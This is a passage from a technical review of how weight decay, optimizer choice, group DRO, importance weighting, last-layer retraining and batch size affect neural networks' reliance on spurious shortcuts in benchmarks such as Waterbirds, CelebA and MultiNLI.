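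Slightly fewer networks learned the rule at a weight decay of 0.4 than at 0.1, so the counts do not support Chou and Hoang's conclusion that stronger decay helps networks learn it. Their other conclusion, that stronger decay prevents networks from keeping the rule, is plausible but uncertain, because some networks also lost it at 0.1 and no run had zero decay.

The relapse may happen because a network must keep relearning whatever decay erases. At λ = 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would remove 63% of a weight's value in about 625 passes through the data, and the runs lasted 15,000 passes. Once a network gets every example right, the gradients that maintain the rule become small, and only a tenth of the examples distinguish the rule from the shortcut.

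### The same shortcut on 4 inputs or 196

Treny Ortega (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*. Each input is a 14-by-14-pixel handwritten digit followed by 196 extra numbers that carry the shortcut. The task is to tell 0 from 1 or 2. The sign of the shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training examples. The shortcut occupies either 4 of the extra inputs, like a small patch in one corner of an image, or all 196, like a faint tint. The sum of its squared values is the same in both cases. The network has one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and trains for 1,500 steps.

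Treny Ortega trained networks with each method at many regularization strengths and compared the methods where the training loss was 0.10. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Shortcut reversed, 4 inputs | Shortcut reversed, 196 inputs | Shortcut removed, 4 inputs | Shortcut removed, 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
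| Adam with L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| SGD, total weight size capped | 47.1% | 47.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| SGD, each weight capped | 76.4% | 20.8% | 98.0% | 93.6% |

All the networks could classify almost every digit when the shortcut was absent, so they had not dropped the core feature. But when the shortcut was present, it overrode the digit in many pictures. It did so much less often with AdamW than with SGD and an L2 penalty when the shortcut was on 4 inputs, but much more often when it was on 196.

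For SGD with an L2 penalty, the two versions of the shortcut are equivalent. Spreading the shortcut over more inputs without changing its total size rotates the input space, and neither SGD nor the sum of squared weights depends on the direction of the axes. AdamW does depend on it, because it treats each weight separately. It divides each weight's update by the size of recent gradients, which limits a typical step to about η, while decay removes ηλ|w| from a weight w. The two cancel when |w| = 1/λ, so a weight cannot grow much beyond that size.

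AdamW therefore acts roughly like a separate cap on every weight, which confines the weights to a box. An L2 penalty acts like a cap on their total squared size, which confines them to a ball. If B is the cap on each weight, a hidden unit's response to a unit-sized shortcut on k inputs is at most

k × B × (1/√k) = B√k

In a box, the largest possible response to the shortcut is 2B when it covers 4 inputs and 14B when it covers 196. In a ball, the largest possible response is the same for both. Weights on the shortcut also limit how large the weights on the digit can be in a ball, but not in a box, so a network constrained to a box gives up very little by using a shortcut spread over many inputs.

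The last two rows of the table show a test of this explanation. In both, Treny Ortega used plain SGD and moved the weights back inside either a ball or a box after each step. Changing only the shape of the limit reproduced both of AdamW's results. The other control, Adam with an L2 penalty, did not show the reversal. Its results did not clearly differ from those of SGD with an L2 penalty in any of 36 comparisons, which covered 12 ways of spreading the shortcut and three training losses. So Adam's division of gradients is not enough to produce the reversal without decoupled decay.

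A linear example in the same paper has an exact solution. The core feature occupies four inputs, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. With no limit on the weights, the best model gives the core feature an overall weight of 0.78 and the shortcut 0.17, and gets about 99.3% of examples right when the shortcut is reversed. With a limit on total squared weight, the weights are 0.49 and 0.27, and this accuracy is 91.9%. At the same loss, a cap on each weight gives 94.3% if the shortcut occupies one input. If it occupies four, both features reach the same cap of 0.43, and accuracy falls to 50%. All three limits increase reliance on the shortcut relative to the core feature, by different amounts.

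The trained networks behaved similarly. As Treny Ortega increased the L2 penalty, accuracy on the reversed shortcut fell well below chance. Without decay, AdamW scored 96.2% with the shortcut on 4 inputs and 95.7% with it on 196. At λ = 20, it scored 75.0% and 31.9%. AdamW's decay therefore still increased reliance on the shortcut, and its better result on 4 inputs is only an advantage over the L2 penalty at the same loss. Bombari and Mondelli had already found a weaker version of this effect in small networks.

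Treny Ortega also tested whether the hidden units still encoded the digit, by fitting new classifiers to their activations on pictures without the shortcut. These classifiers got 97.0% to 98.8% of shortcut-free test pictures right for every training method, but on reversed pictures they scored only 55.2% for SGD with an L2 penalty, and 82.8% and 38.7% for AdamW. The hidden units still encoded the digit but also responded strongly to the shortcut. Last-layer retraining might recover more, because its balanced examples contain the shortcut, so the new classifier can learn to cancel it.

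The results held on three new sets of digits, with twice as many steps, and when the final layer was trained too (Treny Ortega had frozen it in the main runs). But doubling the shortcut's strength removed AdamW's disadvantage on 196 inputs. The box also doesn't explain everything AdamW does. After a random rotation mixed the digit and shortcut inputs, the box and the ball gave about the same accuracy, but AdamW still scored 5.8 to 8.4 points higher than SGD with an L2 penalty.

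The planted shortcut also had its own inputs, whereas a real background or texture overlaps with the object. Deeper networks recombine their inputs at every layer, so a faint tint may become a concentrated signal in later layers. The experiment therefore gives no simple rule for predicting which photographs will cause problems for AdamW.

### Adam's effect without weight decay

The choice of optimizer can change which cue a network uses even without weight decay. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (*The Rich and the Simple*, 2025) added a red patch to pictures of the digit 0 and a green one to pictures of 1 and 2, then swapped the colors at test time. A network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test pictures correctly, and one trained with Adam 86%. Treny Ortega repeated this without any regularization and got 66.2% with SGD and 90.2% with Adam.

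With SGD, the feature with the strongest gradient grows fastest, whereas Adam divides by gradient size, which lets features with weaker gradients grow at a similar pace. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that this difference can affect which features a network learns in an artificial task with one simple feature and one that requires a nonlinear boundary. Gradient descent aligned every hidden unit with the simple feature, while a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient learned both features.

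Another experiment compared the optimizers on pictures with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle was the core feature, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Both optimizers used a weight decay of 0.00001.

| Worst-group accuracy | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| After last-layer retraining | 71.0% | 84.7% |

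Both networks encoded much more about the vehicles than they used. Training with Adam improved both the encoding of this information and the network's reliance on it, but the network still failed on most examples where the digit was misleading.

On the language benchmarks, SGD and Adam both ran without weight decay. Adam's worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher than SGD's on MultiNLI and 26 points higher on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not. SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was 11 points lower, so part of that gap may come from SGD training poorly overall. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Adam's advantage was only 1.5 and 0.6 points, smaller than the variation between runs. The Waterbirds runs also used different decay strengths, 0.0001 for SGD and 0.000001 for Adam.

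Vasudeva and colleagues left open the effects of weight decay and AdamW. In Treny Ortega's experiment, Adam no longer had a clear advantage over SGD once both used an L2 penalty and reached the same loss. The shortcut in that experiment was right 95% of the time instead of always, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the change. But a study that compares SGD without decay to AdamW with decay changes both the optimizer and the decay, and either could be responsible for the result.

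### Planted patches that weight decay suppressed

Some evidence points the other way. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses DecoyMNIST, where every digit image has a small gray patch in a random corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit during training but is random at test time. Ordinary training without weight decay gave a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%.

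Ghitu and colleagues study methods that use masks, which mark the irrelevant pixels in each picture. The simplest, known as R3 or "right for the right reasons", minimizes

loss + α‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf‖² + β‖θ‖²

Here m is the mask, and ∇ₓf is the sensitivity of the output to each pixel. The second term penalizes sensitivity to the masked pixels, and the third is an L2 penalty on the weights θ. This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.4%.

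They then removed some of the masks, expecting the shortcut to return. Accuracy hardly changed, which made them suspect that much of the accuracy came from weight decay. To check, they varied both the decay strength and the share of pictures with masks. On DecoyMNIST, the accuracy of R3 and three other methods dropped quickly when decay moved away from its tuned value, while the share of pictures with masks made no difference. A fifth method, Cert-R4, penalizes the largest change in sensitivity that altering the masked pixels could cause. It worked equally well at every decay strength, as long as some pictures had masks.

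These results suggest that moderate weight decay can reduce reliance on a planted patch. The 22.4% baseline from ordinary training had no weight decay, so some of the improvement to 85.4% may come from the decay instead of the masks. In another experiment, Ghitu and colleagues reduced the decay in proportion to the share of masks, and R3's accuracy fell quickly. The weaker decay could also explain that drop.

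This result may differ from Treny Ortega's because the type of shortcut is different. A single sign is enough to separate two classes, but separating ten digits by shade requires the output to change sharply between similar grays. If that takes large weights, decay would favor the digit's shape. Ghitu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warn that decay also shrinks the weights for core features, which fits the loss of accuracy when they used too much decay.

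The evidence is weaker on their second dataset, DecoyDERM, which has colored patches in the corners of skin-lesion photographs. Accuracy varied little along either axis of their sweep, which more naturally suggests that decay had little effect over that range than that it plays a large role in R3, as they infer. Most methods did slightly worse with fewer masks, so the masks seem to have mattered more than on DecoyMNIST.

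### Equal λ, equal time or equal loss

These experiments disagree partly because the same λ can mean very different amounts of decay. Treny Ortega's AdamW runs at λ = 20 used a learning rate of 0.001 for 1,500 steps, so the learning rate times λ, summed over all steps, is 30. For Truong and Truong's small network at λ = 1, the same sum is about 20, because the training was much longer. Their "strong" decay was therefore closer to Treny Ortega's than the twentyfold difference in λ suggests. Comparing λ across optimizers is even less reliable, because an L2 penalty and decoupled decay limit the weights in different ways.

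Comparing networks after equal training time can also mislead. Networks usually learn the shortcut first, and decay can change how quickly they learn the core feature and whether they keep it. A test after 200 passes might come before one network switches to the core feature but after another has switched. If decay delays the switch, it will look harmful in a short run even if both networks would eventually use the same cue. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, a short run could have the opposite effect by ending before the network returns to the shortcut.

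Matching by training loss avoids both problems but requires choosing a loss, and the choice can reverse the result. With the shortcut on nine inputs, Treny Ortega's box scored 7.8 points below the ball at a training loss of 0.06, 1.8 points above it at 0.10, and 30.1 points above it at 0.14. The main comparison is at a loss of 0.10, about half that of a model that uses only the shortcut. When the shortcut is right just 80% of the time, such a model has a loss of 0.50. A network must then rely mostly on the digit to reach 0.10, and AdamW and SGD with an L2 penalty differed by less than 2 points at that loss. At a loss of 0.25, with the shortcut on 196 inputs, AdamW scored 36 points lower.

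Comparing networks at equal training loss can also hide part of the effect of decay. Examples that contradict the shortcut keep the training loss high until the network learns the core feature or memorizes them. If decay prevents both, the loss stays high because the network relies on the shortcut, and matching the losses removes some of the difference that decay caused. Matching is useful for deciding which of two regularizers does less harm at a given fit. A more direct way to find out whether decay itself increases reliance on the shortcut is to train with one optimizer at several decay strengths, including zero, and test throughout training on examples where the shortcut is reversed.

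## Weight-decay sweeps on image and text benchmarks

Most of the planted-shortcut experiments trained small networks. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, researchers usually fine-tune much larger pretrained networks. In these runs, the same increase in weight decay can raise or lower worst-group accuracy, depending on the loss function.

### One penalty under two training objectives

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It therefore needs a group label for every training example, such as "waterbird on land". They fine-tuned ResNet50 on the photographs and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the sentence pairs. The table gives the models' test accuracies.

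| Benchmark and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, λ = 0.0001 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, λ = 1.0 | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, λ = 0.0001 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, λ = 0.1 | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
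| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, no penalty | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, the stronger L2 penalty cut ERM's worst-group accuracy by 39 points and raised group DRO's by 8. The stronger penalty came with a lower learning rate, but both methods used the same pairs of λ and learning rate, so the change in learning rate alone cannot explain why their results moved in opposite directions.

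Under the weak penalty, both methods classified nearly every training example correctly. When every group's loss is close to zero, the average loss and the highest group loss are too, so the two objectives hardly differ. The networks failed on new waterbirds on land because what they had learned from the 56 training examples of this kind did not generalize.

A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. ERM weights every example equally, so misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land adds about as much to the loss as misclassifying 1.6% of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Under the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group training accuracy fell from 100% to 35.7%, with only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land classified correctly.

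Group DRO prevents that trade-off. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight. If the network depends on the background, the waterbirds on land have a high loss and soon dominate the updates. The network can lower that loss by depending on the bird instead. Group DRO's worst-group training accuracy was still 97.5% under the strong penalty.

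The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group. For ERM on Waterbirds, the gap shrank from 40 points to 14, but this did not help because training accuracy was so low. Group DRO kept its training accuracy high, so a narrower gap meant better test accuracy.

ERM's 21.3% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model followed the background rather than the bird in most of those pictures. On CelebA, the evidence that the penalty harmed ERM is weak, because the drop was 3.3 points and Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for a similar ERM score. Group DRO's 46-point gain on CelebA is much too large to be noise.

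Stopping early had the same pattern of effects on the photographs. The networks made only one pass through the data, about 38 batches on Waterbirds. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, while group DRO's rose to 86.0%. Weight decay at the usual λ hardly shrinks the weights in so few steps, so small weights are not necessary for this pattern. Anything that keeps the network from fitting the exceptions may be enough to produce it.

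On MultiNLI, stopping training after three epochs instead of 20 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 11 points and left ERM's unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues also tried seven weight-decay values from 0.01 to 10 on this dataset, but worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no decay.

Even with the strong penalty, Group DRO generalized worse on small groups. Its gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This gave small groups more priority and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

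Group DRO still helped when the group labels were imperfect. In one CelebA run with the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Lighter decay and last-layer retraining

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned ResNet50 with ERM at seven much smaller values of λ, from 0 to 0.01. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining.

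On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest ordinary worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, the network without weight decay also did worse than the one with light decay in the ordinary test, but it was close to the best after retraining.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that decay made the final layer rely less on the spurious feature without improving the hidden layers. The networks with decay lost their lead when all the networks got a new final layer, and they should have kept it if decay had helped the hidden layers encode hair color. In this range, weight decay seems to reduce reliance on the spurious feature without affecting what the hidden layers encode.

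The 5-point difference may be partly luck. Izmailov and colleagues' repeated CelebA runs at λ = 0.0001 had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If each λ had only one run and decay had no effect, the best and worst of seven runs would typically differ by about 5.7 points. The similar result on Waterbirds makes chance alone less likely.

Such a gain could also come from a shift in how often the network predicts each class. Only 15% of the CelebA training photographs show blond people, so any change that makes the network predict "blond" more often will help blond men, the worst group, even if the change has nothing to do with gender. Retraining on balanced groups removes such a shift, so the gain would disappear after retraining in this case too.

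Either way, weight decay has a small effect compared with retraining the final layer. At λ = 0.0001, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 44.0% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 68.9% to 91.1% on Waterbirds. After retraining, networks trained with ERM were about as good as those trained with group DRO. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come from how its final layer weights the features.

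In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) reached a similar result with the opposite approach. They took a CelebA network that group DRO had trained to 86.3% worst-group accuracy, froze its hidden layers, and fitted a new final layer on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for a network trained with ERM. A separate classifier could still predict gender from the hidden layers with 92.5% accuracy, so group DRO had not removed the information needed for the same shortcut.

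If light decay works through the final layer, decaying only that layer should have a similar effect. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with ERM in *Elastic Representation*. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.9%, compared with 70.0% in published runs of plain ERM. On CelebA it was 44.8%, compared with 45.0%. But average accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.7%, compared with 97.1% in the published runs. Three different penalties in Wen and colleagues' setup gave nearly the same Waterbirds scores, with 78% to 80% in the worst group and 89% to 90% on average. The Waterbirds gain may therefore come from the setup rather than the decay, and an unpenalized run in the same setup would show whether it does.

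### From light to heavy decay

The largest λ in Izmailov and colleagues' image sweeps was 0.01, a tenth of Sagawa and colleagues' strong penalty on CelebA and a hundredth of their strong penalty on Waterbirds. The two studies' results are therefore consistent if light decay helps ERM slightly and heavy decay hurts it.

A smaller λ did not necessarily shrink the weights less, because shrinkage also depends on the learning rate. Izmailov and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.003, 300 times the rate in the strong-penalty runs. At λ = 0.01, each of their early steps shrank the weights by 0.003%, compared with 0.0001% in the strong-penalty CelebA runs, or about 0.001% after allowing for momentum.

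But λ also determines where training settles, which is where the loss gradient on each weight balances the penalty's gradient, λw, whatever the learning rate. A λ of 0.1 or 1.0 can keep the final layer's weights too small to fit the exceptions, but 0.01 may not. Whether the network can still fit its training set probably distinguishes the two studies better than any particular value of λ.

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with AdamW at six weight-decay strengths, from light to heavy. For the last row of the table, they trained BERT from random weights without decay. The last column measures how well the hidden layers encode the shortcut. It shows the worst-group accuracy of a new final layer that they trained to detect the negation words instead of predicting the label.

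| Weight decay | Worst group | Worst group after last-layer retraining | Average accuracy | Detecting negation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 28.9% | 57.0% | 59.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| 0, no pretraining | 26.0% | 45.4% | 59.1% | 94.9% |

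As weight decay rose from 0 to 3, the hidden layers encoded the core features less well and the negation words better, and worst-group accuracy fell by 23 points, which fits the original suspicion well. At a decay of 1, the layers encoded the core features 0.8 points better than without decay, but that difference is too small to mean much. Above 3, the network lost both kinds of feature.

Part of the fall in worst-group accuracy comes from a fall in average accuracy. The table includes two networks without decay, one with and one without pretraining, and a straight line between them allows a rough correction. The network with a decay of 3 had an average accuracy of 74.5%, where the line gives a worst-group accuracy of about 53%, but it scored 43.0%. At a decay of 10, the line gives 34% and the network scored 23.4%. Heavy decay therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points more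 than the fall in average accuracy would predict.

The correction depends on two networks and assumes that the relationship is linear. A third network without decay, which had multilingual pretraining, falls within a point of the line, but its average accuracy of 80.5% is close to that of the standard network, so it provides little evidence about the middle of the range.

Weight decay during fine-tuning also erases what the network learned in pretraining. With Izmailov and colleagues' default batch size and learning-rate schedule, decay alone would remove about 28% of each pretrained weight at a strength of 1, 62% at 3, and 96% at 10. The network with a decay of 10 had average and worst-group accuracy similar to that of the network without pretraining. The network without pretraining also encoded the negation words very well, so the shortcut, unlike the core features, is easy to learn from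 scratch. Heavy decay may therefore favor the shortcut here because it destroys pretrained knowledge of language, rather than because the shortcut needs smaller weights.

The same could apply to the strong penalty on Waterbirds. Over 300 passes through the data, decay alone would shrink the pretrained weights by about 1% at λ = 0.0001, and by about two thirds at λ = 1.0 and the lower learning rate. Yet group DRO did well under the strong penalty, so the network could still recognize birds.

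### Why weighted losses depend on weight decay

Upweighting, like group DRO, gives rare groups more influence on training, but it is simpler. It gives each group the same total weight in the loss or samples each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tried the sampling version and chose λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM with the same choices. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM.

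Importance weights can lose their effect if nothing limits the network's fit. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labeled as dogs early in training, but this effect had almost disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test picture, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

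An L2 penalty of 0.001 restored part of the effect of weighting examples, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton explain this with the maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues. The maximum-margin boundary does not depend on how much each example counts, and a penalty keeps the network's weights too small for training to reach that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives the same explanation for why example weights matter with a strong penalty or early stopping but not with dropout.

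Byrd and Lipton see this as a practical problem, because a practitioner who wants one class to count ten times as much must also find the λ at which a weight of ten has that effect. They know of no principled way to choose this λ.

The experiments on cats and dogs contain no known shortcut, but the effect of group weighting fades in the same way on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues sampled its four groups equally often and set λ to only 0.0001. Worst-group accuracy was 83.7% at the best stopping point but 49.1% at the end of training, after 20 passes through the data, not far above the 44.0% for ERM. The weak penalty did not keep the weighting effective.

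Even a stronger penalty does not always make importance weighting work. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiment with 500 passes over the training data and three random starting points per setting. The effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes, and an L2 penalty of 0.001 again restored some of it when the classes had equal numbers of pictures. When one class had up to 16 times as many pictures as the other, which is when practitioners most want weighting to work, neither the weights nor the penalty corrected the imbalance. Vo tried only one penalty strength, so a larger one might have helped.

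Last-layer retraining mostly avoids the problem. A final layer has far fewer weights than a whole network and often cannot fit all the retraining examples, so its errors must fall somewhere and the weights influence where. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated how large the weights should be. They assume two classes with Gaussian features, a squared loss and no penalty. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

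(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1)·δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The second corrects for limited data. If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the correct weight is 7. At 2.5 examples per feature, no finite weight makes the errors equal. When Stromberg and colleagues retrained the final layer of a ResNet34 on CelebA, smaller retraining sets also needed larger weights. Weighting without decay can therefore work, but only if the retraining set is large enough for the number of features.

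### Rare classes

A rare class differs from a rare group. Blond men are a rare group among blond people, and a network that uses gender as a shortcut for predicting hair color will misclassify them. An animal species that is rare in a photo collection is a rare class, and a network may classify it poorly because it has seen few examples, even if no shortcut misleads it.

Weight decay can help in that situation, even with the ordinary loss. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training pictures as the rarest. With λ set to 0.0002, a typical value in earlier methods, accuracy averaged equally over all classes was 38.3%. Tuning λ alone raised it to 46.1%.

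Their explanation concerns the final layer, which has a separate set of weights for each class. Common classes produce more gradient steps, so their weights grow larger and the network predicts those classes too often. An L2 penalty shrinks large weights by a larger amount, which evens out their sizes. Common classes could also have improved, so the average gain of 8 points does not by itself show how much the rare classes gained.

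In a second stage, Alshammari and colleagues froze the hidden layers and retrained the final layer with a class-balanced loss, weight decay and a cap on each class's weights. This raised accuracy to 53.35%.

Hasegawa and Sato (2023) examined why both stages work in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*. In the first stage, weight decay made the classes easier to separate in the hidden layers, as measured by the variance between classes divided by the variance within classes. On test images from the same kind of unbalanced CIFAR-100, decay raised this ratio from 24 to 67 with a class-balanced loss. With the ordinary loss and decay, the ratio was 107. In the second stage, decay combined with the class-balanced loss gave rare classes larger final-layer weights than common ones.

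The first result does not necessarily contradict Izmailov and colleagues' finding that decay did not improve encoding on CelebA, because separating 100 classes with few examples is a different task from distinguishing hair colors with a network that already has pretrained features. Hasegawa and Sato also proved that the second stage works poorly when there are few classes, and Waterbirds and CelebA have only two. The gains for rare classes are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts in those benchmarks.

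Classes can also respond differently to decay for reasons other than rarity. *Tradeoffs for Higher Accuracy*, a summary of research by Randall Balestriero, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun, describes sets of about 20 ResNets that they trained on ImageNet at different decay strengths. Accuracy was about 47% on both gongs and miniature poodles with very little decay, but 72% on gongs and 22% on poodles with strong decay.

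These figures do not show which cues the networks used. ImageNet also has classes for toy and standard poodles, so strong decay may have made the network worse at telling similar dogs apart without making it rely more on backgrounds. A general loss of detail could explain a drop in either worst-class or worst-group accuracy.

### Shifts without a single shortcut

In many applications, new data differ from the training data in ways that nobody has traced to one spurious cue. Izmailov and colleagues' sweep includes one example, WILDS-FMOW, a collection of satellite images in which the task is to recognize 62 types of building and land use. The training images date from before 2016 and the test images from later. The groups are five world regions, and Africa and Oceania each supply about 2% of the training images.

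The satellite benchmark was the only image benchmark in the sweep where some weight decay clearly helped the hidden layers encode the core features. Satellite images look unlike the ImageNet photographs the network was pretrained on, so it had to learn more of its features during the run. Decay may matter more for encoding in such cases. Last-layer retraining measures something slightly different here. The new final layer learns from validation images taken in the later period, so some of the improvement from 31.4% to 41.6% at the default λ comes from adapting to newer images.

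A higher score in the worst region may reflect better overall accuracy rather than less sensitivity to the shift. Izmailov and colleagues tested 40 networks that differed in architecture and pretraining on these images, and accuracy in the worst region rose roughly in line with average accuracy. Any change that improves a network overall should therefore also improve its worst region. To isolate the effect of decay, researchers would need to compare networks with equal average accuracy, as in the rough correction for MultiNLI above, where heavy decay left worst-group accuracy lower than average accuracy predicted. The published FMOW comparison does not separate the networks by decay strength, so it cannot show whether the same happens with satellite images.

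### Choosing λ and the role of pretraining

These studies often chose the best λ using information that practitioners lack. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly across backgrounds in their Waterbirds validation set, and in their main comparison they chose λ by worst-group accuracy. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as unbalanced as the training data.

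Choosing by average accuracy can lead to the wrong weight-decay setting. In the CelebA results above, group DRO's average accuracy was 94.7% with the weak penalty and 93.5% with the strong one. Selecting on the average would have kept the weak penalty and missed the 46-point gain in the worst group. With ERM, it would have favored the strong penalty, which had a better average but slightly lower worst-group accuracy.

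Even with group labels, the choice of λ depends on few examples, because the validation sets contain only 133 waterbirds on land and 182 blond men. For an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 4 points in groups of this size, so small differences between values of λ are hard to detect.

Pretraining limits what a weight-decay sweep on Waterbirds can show. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet50 pretrained only on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer on balanced Waterbirds data, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network first raised this to only 92.9%. For a larger network, ConvNext Large, it rose from 94.0% to 94.3%. The pretrained hidden layers already had features that distinguish the two kinds of bird, so a sweep during fine-tuning tests whether decay makes the network forget or ignore those features much more than whether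 decay would have stopped the network from learning them.

Training from random weights would test that directly, but only if the network still learned the task well. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues' randomly initialized ResNet50 was not competitive with the pretrained ones, and Truong and Truong's small networks stayed below 10% accuracy in the worst group at every λ. CelebA is a better candidate because it has 34 times as many training photographs as Waterbirds, and the gap between random and pretrained starting weights was much smaller there.

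## Experiments with other regularizers

Varying λ changes the weights, the noise in training and the fit to the training data all at once, so it is hard to tell from a sweep whether a network relies more on spurious features because it has fewer features to use. Other regularizers can help separate the effect of having fewer features from reliance on spurious ones. L1 penalties can make a network drop the core feature, and early stopping lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the photographs. But several other methods reduce reliance on shortcuts, and some of them also make the network simpler.

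### Small batches and gradient noise

As D'Angelo and colleagues suggested, the random error in SGD's batch gradients can act as a regularizer. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that at a small learning rate η, the average path of SGD stays close to the path of smooth descent on a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4) × (average of ‖∇L_k(w)‖² over batches)

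Here ∇L_k is the gradient on batch k. The average equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. This variance is zero for gradient descent on the whole dataset, and in SGD it grows as the batches shrink.

In the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues, the variance term penalizes the shortcut. The shortcut there has scale B and the wrong sign in a few examples, the exceptions, so batches differ only in their share of exceptions. With the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), the squared distance between the gradient of an exception and that of an ordinary example is

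4e^(−2w_c) × (sinh²(Bw_s) + B²cosh²(Bw_s))

where w_c is the core weight and w_s the spurious one. This is smallest at w_s = 0 and falls as w_c grows, so the variance term favors the core feature. If 5% of examples are exceptions, their share varies with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points between batches of 8, but only 1.4 points between batches of 256.

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* that SGD reduces reliance on the spurious feature in linear models, whereas full-batch gradient descent does not and may increase it. According to Papernotes' web summary of the paper, the shortcut must have a large scale, exceptions to it must make up less than a third of the data, and the batches must be small enough relative to the shortcut's scale.

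The same summary gives these worst-group accuracies for deep networks. Each figure for the two image datasets is the best result across six learning rates. The experiments on the two text datasets used a fixed learning rate.

| Batch size | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.7% | 46.0% | 60.7% | 76.8% |
| 16 | 77.7% | 51.9% | 59.7% | 76.6% |
| 64 | 67.9% | 40.5% | 53.4% | 75.8% |
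| 128 | 70.4% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 75.8% |

The trend is clearest on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CivilComments, average accuracy was about the same at batch sizes 8 and 128 (91.8% and 92.0%), so the 7-point drop in worst-group accuracy does not come from worse training overall. This agrees with *The Silent Helper*, which reports that stronger gradient noise raises worst-group accuracy and that better overall generalization does not fully explain the gain. On MultiNLI, average accuracy fell along with worst-group accuracy, and on CelebA the scores went up and down.

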